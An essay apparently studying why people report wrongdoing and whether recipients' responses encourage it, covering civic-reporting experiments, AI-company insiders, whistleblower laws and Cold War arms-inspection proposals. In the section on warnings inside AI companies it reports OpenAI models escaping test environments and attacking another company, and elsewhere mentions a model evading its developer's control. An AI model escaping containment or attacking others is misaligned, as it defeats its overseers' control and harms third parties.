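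Encouragement alone may also increase reporting. Buntaine and colleagues describe another Ugandan experiment, in which local officials sent messages urging people to report problems with public services. Over six months, the share who reported at least once rose from about 3.4 to 4.7 percent.

### Reports of corruption without any promised response

An experiment in Nigeria shows that people may report more even when nobody offers them a response. In *Motivating the adoption of new community-minded behaviors*, Blair, Littman and Paluck (2019) describe a preliminary survey of 345 people there, of whom 30 percent considered it useless to report corruption and 50 percent considered it dangerous. They then worked with an anticorruption group to set up a free text-message line, and tried two ways of encouraging people in 106 communities to use it. Neither promised an investigation, but people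 who asked learned that an activist organization would use the reports.

One campaign distributed a feature film in two versions, both of which advertised the number for reporting corruption by text. Only half the communities received the version with scenes of characters texting reports. The scenes increased messages by 0.007 per community per day, with a confidence interval that reached down to zero. The other campaign sent a text message to every customer of the largest phone company, who could report corruption by replying. The text brought in about five messages per community on the day it arrived, roughly one of which was a concrete report of corruption. Three days later the effect had fallen to 0.2 messages a day.

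In total, 241 people sent concrete reports. That is very few compared with the 683,000 people on the text message's list, but earlier campaigns had brought in at most 140 reports a year from all of Nigeria. The film seems to have produced a few more reports, but viewers of the reporting scenes were also more likely to say that their community considered reporting dangerous.

The experiment by Blair and colleagues shows that the effort of reporting matters, which the formula used earlier leaves out. Some people apparently wanted to report and had lacked only a number or a reminder. The rapid decline suggests that an invitation prompts those people only once. Recipients would probably need to act on reports to keep them coming, as in Kampala, but nobody tested that in Nigeria. The experiment didn't vary what happened to the reports, so it doesn't test perceived efficacy.

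### What people do after an internal report fails

An employee whose manager ignores her report can repeat it, take it outside the organization, leave, or say nothing more. Peter Buxtun repeated his complaint, left the Public Health Service, and then went to the press.

In the formula, a failed internal report lowers the D of another report to the same manager. It may raise the D of an outside report, because the wrong now looks less likely to be corrected without one. But an outside report also becomes riskier. The employer already knows which employee complained, and will suspect her if an inspector visits or a newspaper runs a story, even if she gives no name. If the employer has already punished her for the internal report, though, she may have little left to lose by going outside.

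None of the studies described so far followed employees from a failed report to what they did next, so it is unclear how often each of these happens. Famous cases can give the wrong impression. Suppose that 1,000 employees make internal reports that fail, and 20 of them then go to a regulator. A study of those 20 would find that all of them had reported internally first, and a reader might conclude that ignoring employees drives them to regulators, even though 98 percent of the ignored employees never went to one.

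In the accountants' survey, those who expected internal reports to fail were more inclined to leave but no more inclined to report externally, which suggests that leaving deserves more attention than it gets. However, the survey measured plans, not actions, and people also leave jobs for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing.

FixMyStreet data can be used to estimate how many users stop reporting, though only for minor problems and for new reports rather than repeated ones. By the estimates above, about 88 percent of users whose first problem was not marked as fixed would send no further report within a year, compared with about 82 percent of those whose problem was marked as fixed. Most users who stopped after a failed report would therefore have stopped after a successful one too, perhaps because they had nothing more to report. Similarly, if a survey found that most ignored employees never reported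 again, researchers would need to compare them with employees whose reports were acted on before attributing the silence to the employer's inaction.

People do sometimes report the same problem again. In Buenos Aires, the original complainants contacted the city again when a repair was faulty. They had just seen the city respond, and a bad repair is easy to show. An employee who suspects that her firm has only hidden the fraud better is in a much weaker position to report again.

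### Acknowledging, explaining and correcting

The recipient of a report can acknowledge it, which shows only that it arrived. It can also explain the outcome, including why it decided not to act, or correct the wrong, with or without telling the person who reported it. Acknowledgement tends to take organizations the least effort, so it would be useful to know whether it is enough to encourage later reporting.

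The Kampala experiment can't settle this, because residents in the responsive zones got acknowledgements and better service together. Buntaine and colleagues combined the two on purpose, arguing that residents would not believe messages about improvements they couldn't see, and would not connect an improvement with their own reports unless someone told them. To check whether the weekly messages had simply worked as reminders, they excluded all reports that arrived after those messages and got much the same results. Everyone in the responsive zones received the same general messages, so the experiment didn't test what happens when reporters learn what became of their own reports.

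FixMyStreet sent an email when somebody marked a problem as fixed, so the effect of the email is hard to separate from the effect of any actual repair. Sjoberg and colleagues could not check whether the problems had really been fixed. If many had not, some of the apparent effect of being heard came from the email alone.

Buenos Aires provides the clearest evidence that correcting a problem can by itself lead to more reporting, at least when people can see the correction. The neighbours who started complaining hadn't complained before, so they had received no acknowledgement or explanation and had only seen or heard about the work.

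None of these experiments isolates the effect of explaining the outcome to the reporter, though explanation may matter most in cases of suspected wrongdoing. An honest investigation will sometimes find that nothing was wrong, or that the evidence was too weak to act on. The reporter then sees no correction, and without an explanation she can't tell whether her report was investigated or ignored. A good explanation might keep her willing to report next time, but she might just as easily take it as an excuse, especially if it comes from the people she accused. An experiment could test this by giving some reporters a bare acknowledgement and others a specific account of what the recipient found, while handling all their reports the same way.

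### From pavements to wrongdoing at work

A resident who reports a pothole risks a few minutes of her time. Under the formula, a greater risk doesn't necessarily make responses matter less, because correcting a serious wrong is also worth more. Take the engineer from the earlier example, who values restored brake tests at 100 units. If the recipient's record raises D by 10 percentage points, her motive to report rises from 14 units to 24, enough to overcome an expected loss of 15. If reporting would probably end her career, and her expected loss is 150, the same increase doesn't change her decision. So responses should matter most to people who are already close to reporting, and the city experiments can't show how many employees are.

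A second difference is that many residents come across a new problem every few months, while an employee may see serious wrongdoing once in a career. Unlike FixMyStreet users, employees can rarely learn from their own earlier reports and have to rely on other people's, so the Buenos Aires result is more relevant to whistleblowing than the FixMyStreet one.

The neighbours in Buenos Aires could see the new pavement, but a report inside a company may lead to a warning letter in a personnel file, a cancelled contract or a confidential settlement, which the people who might report next will never see. Outcomes are also hidden when an inspectorate keeps its investigations secret to protect its sources. It could publish how many reports it received and how many led to a correction, without naming anyone, but employees would have to take those figures on trust. More detailed accounts would be more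 convincing, but they would also make it easier for a wrongdoer to work out who had reported them.

A city government is also not usually the wrongdoer when a pavement breaks, so it has no reason to deny the crack or punish the person who reported it. A manager who gets a complaint about his own department has reason to do both, so his silence may mean that he is stalling, and his assurances are less credible than a city's. The Nigerian experiment is closer to the manager's situation, since people were reporting politicians and the police, but it is the one that didn't vary the response to reports.

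Even a good record may not carry over to other subjects or other recipients. Five weeks after the Kampala experiment, residents who had received responses trusted the government no more than the others did, and were no more willing to volunteer for a similar scheme covering other public services. *Service Cynicism* points out that a government is a collection of partly independent agencies, which differ in how well they get citizens to take part. So an employee who has given up on reporting to her manager may still be willing to try a regulator. Similarly, a regulator's good record on factory safety may do little to convince someone who knows about fraud that reporting it would work.

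## What AI company staff expect from their employers and governments

Employees of the leading AI companies have little record by which to judge the government offices that would take their reports, because those offices are so new. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at these companies, asked some of them what they expected. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch report that every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and he and Ganz argue in the article that California should get better at handling reports. They don't give the number of respondents, the date of the survey or how AIWI recruited them.

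### What a unanimous answer is worth

If AIWI had picked employees at random, we could learn a lot from even a very small survey. If 74 percent of all employees lacked confidence in the government, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that ten randomly chosen employees would all say so. Ten unanimous answers would therefore suggest that the true share is higher than 74 percent.

But AIWI almost certainly couldn't pick at random, since no outsider has a list of these companies' staff. People who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they may have thought harder about where a report could go. Suppose half of all employees lack confidence, and they are five times as likely to answer as the other half. A survey with eight respondents would then be unanimous 23 percent of the time. With 20 respondents, those who lack confidence would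 have to be about 20 times as likely to answer for the chance of unanimity to reach even 38 percent. The difference in who chose to answer could therefore easily explain the result if AIWI heard from a handful of people, but not if it heard from fifty.

The question also combines two beliefs: that officials would understand a technical warning and that they would act on it. An employee who doubts only the first would give the same answer as one who doubts only the second. Ganz and Koch take the result as a sign that governments lack expertise, which is plausible, since an office told that a model has evaded its developer's control has to understand the claim, test it and work out what to do. But hiring experts wouldn't reassure employees who doubt that politicians would ever stop a large company.

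People with low confidence may still report. The engineer in the earlier example would surely have ticked "Not Very Confident", since she gave her report an 18 percent chance of working, but she still reported the skipped brake tests.

The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with Koch, gives other results from what appears to be the same survey. About half of the respondents weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. More than 90 percent couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and most insiders didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. Some silence at AI companies may therefore come from uncertainty about whether there is anything to report, rather than from fear or a belief that reporting is futile. The host, Nathan Labenz, has donated to AIWI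 and volunteered for it, so both accounts of the survey come from people who support AIWI's work.

AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, and the questions cover barriers to speaking up and the choice of reporting channel. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls where people enter the survey, asks about details only insiders would know and looks for contradictory answers. These checks don't stop the most worried employees from being the most likely to respond. AIWI has promised a report, but AIWI's *Publications* didn't list it among the group's five latest in July 2026.

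### Warnings inside the companies

Employees have more evidence when they judge their own executives. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives about the testing, saying that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security protocols. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints this account from the New York Times, whose reporters saw messages between staff and executives. Two employees also said that workers had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly each time.

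An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognized "a need to move faster". The executives were presumably able to order more monitoring but unwilling to do so. An employee who gets no answer can suppose that her email got lost, but these two employees learned that the company had put the release date first.

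Later events may have changed what staff expect. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and then dropped the release of its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. An employee could take this as evidence that the company has started to listen. Or she could conclude that it listens only after something has gone badly wrong, and so still expect little from a warning about a new kind of problem, even though that is when a warning could do the most good.

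Some complaints are much older. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded from these conversations that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If the warnings contributed to that move, they took almost four years to do so, and the summer's attacks are a more obvious cause.

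Neither story shows how often OpenAI ignores complaints from its staff, because journalists, like colleagues, mostly hear about the ones that failed. Employees who read the stories may still come to expect little from reporting a concern.

The company's response may also depend on which part of it gets the report. Patrick Wardle, an outside security researcher, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted OpenAI's head of security and friends at the company, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. An employee without such connections could reasonably expect less from the company.

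Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, comes closer to measuring expectations. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies and reports that researchers and employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in training a recent model.

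Mills doesn't say how many of her sources held this view. She also describes debates over whether to release the most powerful models or train new ones at all, so many of these employees are speaking up, whatever they expect to come of it. Most are objecting to a company's strategy rather than reporting a breach of its rules. They may be right to expect little from a single complaint, just as the federal employees who saw waste had reason to doubt that a complaint would fix a badly run programme.

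### Silence or a different recipient

Someone who expects nothing from her employer or the government could give up or go to a journalist. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes 22 cases in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns. The insider's name is public in six. Journalists reported the other 16 between March 2025 and February 2026 without naming the insiders.

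All six named insiders tried internal channels first. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking inside Google for an explanation of the censored search engine it was secretly building for the Chinese government, then resigned and campaigned publicly against it. Google ended the project. Shane Jones took his concerns about violent and sexualized pictures from Microsoft's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate, and Microsoft changed some safety features but kept the product on sale. AIWI found some change at the company in every named case. It says that in the anonymous cases, internal channels didn't exist for the concern, were inadequate or were part of the problem.

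These cases show that some insiders look for another recipient when an internal report fails, as Peter Buxtun did. Like other well-known cases, they leave out the people who gave up, so they can't show how common this response is. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Cases that changed something at a company attract more attention, so six successes out of six is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new report will work.

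The 16 anonymous cases also can't show that insiders prefer journalists to governments, because AIWI identified them as disclosures made through journalists, and a confidential report to a regulator would normally stay out of the news. The cases involved more than 16 people, since one at xAI alone involved more than 30 current and former workers. At least one case hardly counts as whistleblowing, since it concerns engineers who expressed concern internally during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military use of Anthropic's models.

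At least three of the six named insiders, Jones, Lukasz Krupski and Frances Haugen, did turn to public authorities. Krupski's reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million Tesla vehicles, and Haugen's testimony about Facebook influenced new laws in the EU and Britain. Car safety already had a regulator that could order a recall. In one of the anonymous cases, insiders said that OpenAI had cut its safety tests of new models from months to days. This probably broke no law at the time, so an insider who wanted the tests restored had little reason to expect more from an official than from a newspaper. Perceived efficacy could therefore explain much of the choice of newspapers over officials, but so could fear, because a journalist can keep a source's name out of the story.

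If low confidence in government mostly leads staff to report to others, such as journalists, AIWI's survey result is less alarming for the public than it first appears. Journalists can put pressure on an institution, as Jean Heller did on the Public Health Service, but they can't order an AI company to hand over a model for testing. Insiders also can't safely give a newspaper the technical details that a regulator might need, so some concerns that an official could have acted on will presumably never reach anyone outside the company.

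### What official recipients can do

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, lets employees report to the state's Attorney General. As Ganz and Koch describe it, all employees of the companies it covers can report that their employer has broken the law or made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. They can do so inside the company, to the Attorney General or to a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Only employees whose job covers critical safety incidents have the same protection when they report simply that a catastrophic risk exists. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the potential for a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legislature removed protections for outside organizations that test the models, so their contracts can still forbid them to tell anyone what they find.

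The Attorney General may have trouble getting a danger corrected even if he believes the report. Ganz and Koch say that companies must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but don't have to update it when they discover a new risk or act on that risk before it does harm. A report that a company lied about its safety measures would give him grounds to act, but he may have none if the company told the truth and the model is dangerous anyway. Employees who see such a danger could have good reason to doubt that reporting it would work, however expert and sympathetic his office is.

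His office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. This would help with the lack of understanding that employees may have had in mind when they answered AIWI's survey, though one person could struggle with several complicated reports at once. Before California passed the law, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggested that how the state handles reports could matter even more than protecting the people who make them. LawAI, a research group, proposed a dedicated hotline or office, partly so that companies could trust it to keep trade secrets safe. Such an office would also need practice with real reports to become good at handling them, so it could stay inexperienced if employees wait until it looks competent.

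In Europe, reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. In November 2025, when the office had just opened a whistleblowing channel, Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might use it if no expert recipient existed at home. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand information from the companies that develop these models and to fine them. In principle, this makes it better able than California to act on a technical report. But a fine doesn't guarantee a lasting correction, and a company could withdraw a model from Europe while continuing the same work elsewhere.

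The EU's legal protection for people who report breaches of its AI law also began only in August 2026, so the channel was open for about nine months without that protection. An engineer in San Francisco may get little help from European law if her American employer fires her. Reporting to the AI Office might give her a better chance of getting the problem corrected than reporting to the Attorney General, but less protection.

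In the United States, employees who want federal protection do not yet have it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

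The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the federal Attorney General and Congress, as well as to people inside the company with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. She would therefore expect to lose less from retaliation, but the outside recipients all exist already, and protecting her wouldn't make them better at understanding AI or more willing to act.

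Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill protects people who report a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A company that fired an employee who reported a danger could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the law didn't protect her. She would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company had done too little about it. Gitau and colleagues recommend removing the "appropriately respond" wording.

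They also want the bill to protect people who go public when reporting through official channels has failed or is futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Under this rule, whether an employee keeps her job could depend on her belief that nobody would act. A court would probably ask whether she had good reason to believe it. Emails in which executives refuse to add monitoring would be much better evidence that she did than a survey of her colleagues' confidence in the government.

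A recipient of a report, such as Congress, can be willing to act and still be unable to get the problem corrected. Six Meta whistleblowers gave information to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing in September 2025 on whether the company had buried research on child safety. Two testified in public and four stayed anonymous. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a letter that Senator Grassley sent the company in July 2026, after his office heard an allegation that Meta had dismissed two of the anonymous whistleblowers for cooperating. He asked for Meta's account and complained that it had never fully answered a letter he sent in April 2025. A Meta employee could conclude that senators will listen to her and speak up for her, but that they can't get Meta to answer their letters fully.

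### Evidence of fear

Staff who say that nobody would act on a report may also be afraid, with some reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity, or 85 percent of his family's net worth according to AIWI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

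The risk of losing this much equity can deter someone from reporting even when a report is likely to work. If the engineer in the earlier example stood to lose 1,000 units from retaliation instead of 50, she would stay silent even if she were certain that a report would work. Kokotajlo had far more at stake than his salary and spoke anyway, perhaps because someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe puts a very high value on preventing it. His colleagues may not share that view, or may not be able to afford to risk their equity.

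OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this. Her former colleagues can't rule out retaliation, and those who suspect it may keep quiet even if the company is telling the truth.

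Going to a journalist isn't safe either. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compares news stories with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had access to the leaked information. If staff believe the tool works, they have more reason to fear being identified after an anonymous disclosure, and some who would have gone to the press may tell nobody.

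Others expect punishments that a law would struggle to prevent. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post from AIWI's campaign for more openness, quotes an insider who expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another didn't know the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The post says employees suspect that reports would be ineffective or make their working lives harder, but doesn't say how many gave each reason.

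These examples show that fear of retaliation is reasonable, but they don't show that it is the main reason for silence. The survey results AIWI has released cover whether respondents thought the government would act, but not how many feared retaliation. As an outside tester of GPT-4, Labenz thought the testing was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and he took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He says the company dropped him from the programme for doing so. An employee who hears that story learns that even a report to the board may fail, and that she can lose access to the information she would need to report again.

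### What companies tell staff about reports

A company could raise staff's expectations that a report will work by telling them who handles it and what usually follows. When AIWI launched its campaign, OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted companies that had published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. An employee could reasonably worry that such a team would put limiting the company's liability ahead of correcting the wrong.

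OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026. The Information, as quoted in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*, reported that the new version puts the compliance team in charge of reports and links to the California Attorney General's whistleblowing hotline. The new version met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part. The hotline link may raise perceived efficacy more than the change of team, because it gives staff a way to reach someone outside the company, and the compliance team still works for OpenAI.

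Whoever receives a report also needs the authority to investigate it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, asked companies whether the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can start an investigation without permission. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said they need management's approval. Another said they can investigate on their own, even when the complaint concerns senior management, and can bring in outside experts. At the first company, an executive accused of ignoring safety tests, or a colleague who depends on him, might get to decide whether anyone investigates. Staff who know this have good reason to expect less from a report, but if the company keeps its policy secret, staff can't take it into account.

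Even a well-designed policy describes only what should happen, so AIWI also asks companies to publish how their reporting systems perform. Labenz suggests figures such as the number of reports, response times, complaints of retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. A company could have a high response rate even if most of its replies are refusals, so staff would learn more from the share of reports that led to a correction. But at a company that gets only four or five serious reports a year, even that figure could help a manager guess who had complained.

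## How international inspection bodies have handled insider information

In March 1958 pollsters asked 3,629 people in six countries whether they would tell an international organization about someone secretly making forbidden weapons in their own country. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed the poll for Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a study of how inspectors might enforce a ban on nuclear weapons and large missiles. The poll comes closer than any of the workplace studies to asking whether insiders would report to a verification body, although the organization was hypothetical and very few respondents would ever see secret weapons work.

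### A poll on "inspection by the people"

The pollsters asked whether people favoured a worldwide organization that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. They also asked whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make such weapons, and whether respondents would themselves report an attempt they knew about to the organization's office in their country.

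| Country | People asked | Favour the organization | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

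Evan expected support to fall from each question to the next, because a duty to report might mean informing on a friend, a neighbour or one's own government. Support did fall in Britain, France, West Germany and India. It rose in the United States, so at least 10 percent of Americans must have said they would report to an organization without having said they favoured it.

Among the Americans who volunteered reasons, those who opposed the organization often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report mostly talked about obeying the law. Obeying the law falls under E in the earlier formula, the value a person places on having acted whatever the result. But the comments don't show that Americans would report to an organization they thought useless, because someone might doubt that inspectors could catch Russian cheats and still expect them to catch an American one.

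Nobody asked the respondents whether they expected the organization to act or what they thought would happen to them if they reported. The poll therefore can't show whether either belief affected their answers.

The wording also made reporting sound easier than it would be for most insiders. The pollsters asked about "someone in" the country, which could mean a criminal gang or foreign agents. Reporting people like that helps one's own government, but an engineer on a secret government project would have to report both her employer and her state. The pollsters also told respondents to suppose that they knew about the weapons, while a real insider might only suspect.

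Evan's check on the questions gives some reason to think that people missed the conflict of loyalties. He put them to 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' group that stressed patriotism and military strength, and 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons. As he expected, more of the scientists said they would report, but the figures were 84 percent of the scientists and 59 percent of the Legion members. Evan concluded that many respondents were probably thinking about peace or obeying the law rather than about putting the world before their country.

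Across the six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Scientists and engineers are the people most likely to recognize a violation, so a greater willingness to report among them would be encouraging. However, the sample included only 51 of them, and Evan combined their answers across countries. Americans made up 44 percent of the whole sample, and 80 percent of Americans across all occupations said they would report. If most of the 51 were American, much of the gap could be due to nationality rather than profession.

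In all six countries, the people who worried most about nuclear war were also the most willing to report. This fits the idea that people are more willing to report when they place a higher value, V, on correcting the wrong.

Melman accepted that people might not do what they told a pollster, but argued that even if only half of them did, inspectors would have massive support. The choice of half is arbitrary. Stated intentions were a weak guide to actual reporting even in the workplace studies, which dealt with ordinary misconduct that people could easily picture. There was also no Soviet poll, and Melman doubted that one would mean much in a country where people risked serious reprisals for criticizing the government. Inspectors would need insiders most in such countries.

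### Why one report might be enough

Melman wanted the public's help because physical inspection left gaps. Aircraft could not find missiles that were already well hidden, and inspectors had no reliable way to check a country's account of its past weapons production. In one case he cites, a small arms workshop sat in the middle of a tannery that smelled so bad that inspectors would not go in, but anyone who worked there would have known about the workshop. *Psychological inspection* (1960), from the American research institute RAND, likewise proposed detecting violations through the people who knew about them rather than by searching places.

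Melman estimated that building the 200 to 400 large missiles needed to devastate a big country would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, and a single defector could expose it. If 1,000 people know about a secret programme and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99.99 percent. A team that Melman asked to plan ways of cheating thought that as few as six people could operate some deadly weapons. With six people, at the same 1 percent chance each, the chance of a report is about 6 percent.

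This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they may not. If there is a 50 percent chance that everyone in the programme thinks the inspectors are powerless and so nobody reports, the chance of a report cannot exceed 50 percent, however many people know. A large workforce is therefore much less of a safeguard if its members share a low opinion of the inspectors.

Far fewer people may know about a violation than take part in it. Melman noted that American industrial workers often made parts without knowing what they were for. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, pointed out that the number who know depends on what the treaty forbids. If the superpowers agreed to keep over a thousand missiles each, neither could build enough extra ones to upset the balance without many thousands of people knowing. If they agreed to give up nuclear weapons, a handful of scientists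 and politicians might secretly build three or four warheads small enough for suitcases.

A secret programme can also choose people who believe in it. Melman claimed that public support on the scale the poll found could have frustrated the secret rearmament of Weimar Germany and clandestine military activity in Palestine. But by his own account, both efforts drew on strong ideological commitment in large parts of the population. The average citizen's willingness to report may be a poor guide to that of the people a government would trust with such work.

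### Duty, protection and confidence in the recipient

Melman wanted treaties to oblige citizens to report violations and inspectors to protect those who did, if necessary by helping them leave the country. To check whether anyone was interfering with the mail, inspectors would post test letters to themselves from all over the country and see whether any went missing or showed signs of tampering. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed asylum for informants and their families. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars. The accused government would pay it, and would get the money back if the information proved wrong.

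These measures would make reporting safer, easier or more profitable, but they would do less to convince people that a report would lead to a correction. Portnoy also doubted that they would work, because a hostile government could block the reward and stop the informant from leaving. He expected most people to do nothing if a treaty required them to report and their government forbade it.

Portnoy thought a reporting system needed enough willing people, a secure channel, a public able to recognize violations, and a recipient able to tell whether reports were true. Without such a recipient, false reports could make real ones hard to find or set off repeated international crises. He took the European Commission on Human Rights as a model. It had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953, and had rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment and about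 150 more after hearing from it. That left 53 applications, or roughly one in 87. Strict screening saves the recipient time, but an insider who knew only the overall figure could easily conclude that her report had no chance, even if her evidence was much better than average.

For arms control, Portnoy suggested passing each report to a rival power, which would be better able to establish the facts because it could check the report against satellite pictures and its own intelligence. But this might frighten insiders off, since their government could plausibly accuse anyone who reported to the inspectors of informing the enemy.

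The physicist Joseph Rotblat took up the idea again after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need both technical inspection and monitoring by society at large, because even a few hidden warheads could give a cheating state great power. He wanted citizens to have a legal right and duty to report violations. He also wanted scientists to keep registers of specialists and watch for unexplained job changes or gaps in their publications.

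Rotblat came close to making perceived efficacy a condition of the scheme. He said the scheme needed an international authority capable of ensuring compliance, and thought a UN agency would inspire enough confidence because the UN's standing had risen so much since the Cold War. But he had no data on whether potential reporters shared that confidence, because the poll he relied on, Evan's, did not cover it. He also misread part of the poll, writing that men and women had answered alike when in India 69 percent of men and 44 percent of women said they would report.

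Some of Rotblat's safeguards against false reports could also put honest reporters at risk. He wanted the authority that received reports to disregard anonymous ones, investigate whether reporters were acting in good faith, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. This should reduce hoaxes, but an honest engineer would have to give her name to an office that her government might have infiltrated.

Governments have shown little interest in the idea. Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons didn't agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause", according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University. Civilian monitoring has grown anyway, mostly through outside groups that study satellite images and public data. According to the report, these groups are mainly based in the United States and Western Europe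 and tend to look at countries that already worry Western leaders. An insider in a country that few of them watch may find it harder to get outside support for her claims.

### North Korea's refusal of a special inspection

An inspection body that is willing to pursue a tip still depends on states to give it the legal power to do so and access to the site, and on other states to enforce the agreement if the accused state won't comply.

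The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection if a state doesn't provide enough information for the agency to do its job. It first did so over suspected undeclared material in North Korea. According to an IAEA fact sheet, inspectors found in 1992 that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to be connected with waste storage. When North Korea refused, the Director General, Hans Blix, invoked the special inspection procedure in February 1993. The agency's governing board backed him in two resolutions and, according to a later IAEA report, decided that access was essential and urgent.

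North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on it to comply. Within about two months, the agency had used its strongest legal power and gone to the Security Council. It was clearly willing to act, but it could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

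North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993 and let inspectors do limited work. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from establishing what the reactor had produced. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactors North Korea had declared, and IAEA staff monitored the freeze for about eight years. The freeze was a partial correction, but the agency never verified North Korea's original declaration, despite 17 rounds of technical talks.

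The IAEA's account of how the dispute with North Korea began mentions no insider. The suspicion came from the agency's own analysis. In November 1993, Blix told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not claimed that North Korea was diverting nuclear material to weapons but could not prove that it wasn't (Los Angeles Times, 1993). An engineer from the plant might have settled that question, which could have made it easier to persuade other states to pressure North Korea. But she could not have opened the sites to inspectors, and the government, which had already refused the agency and the Security Council, might well have refused them again.

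In October 2002 the IAEA had to deal with outside information when the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium for weapons. The agency wrote to North Korea in November to ask about it and offered talks, but got no reply. Its board then passed a resolution insisting on an answer, which the North Korean foreign minister rejected. In late December North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

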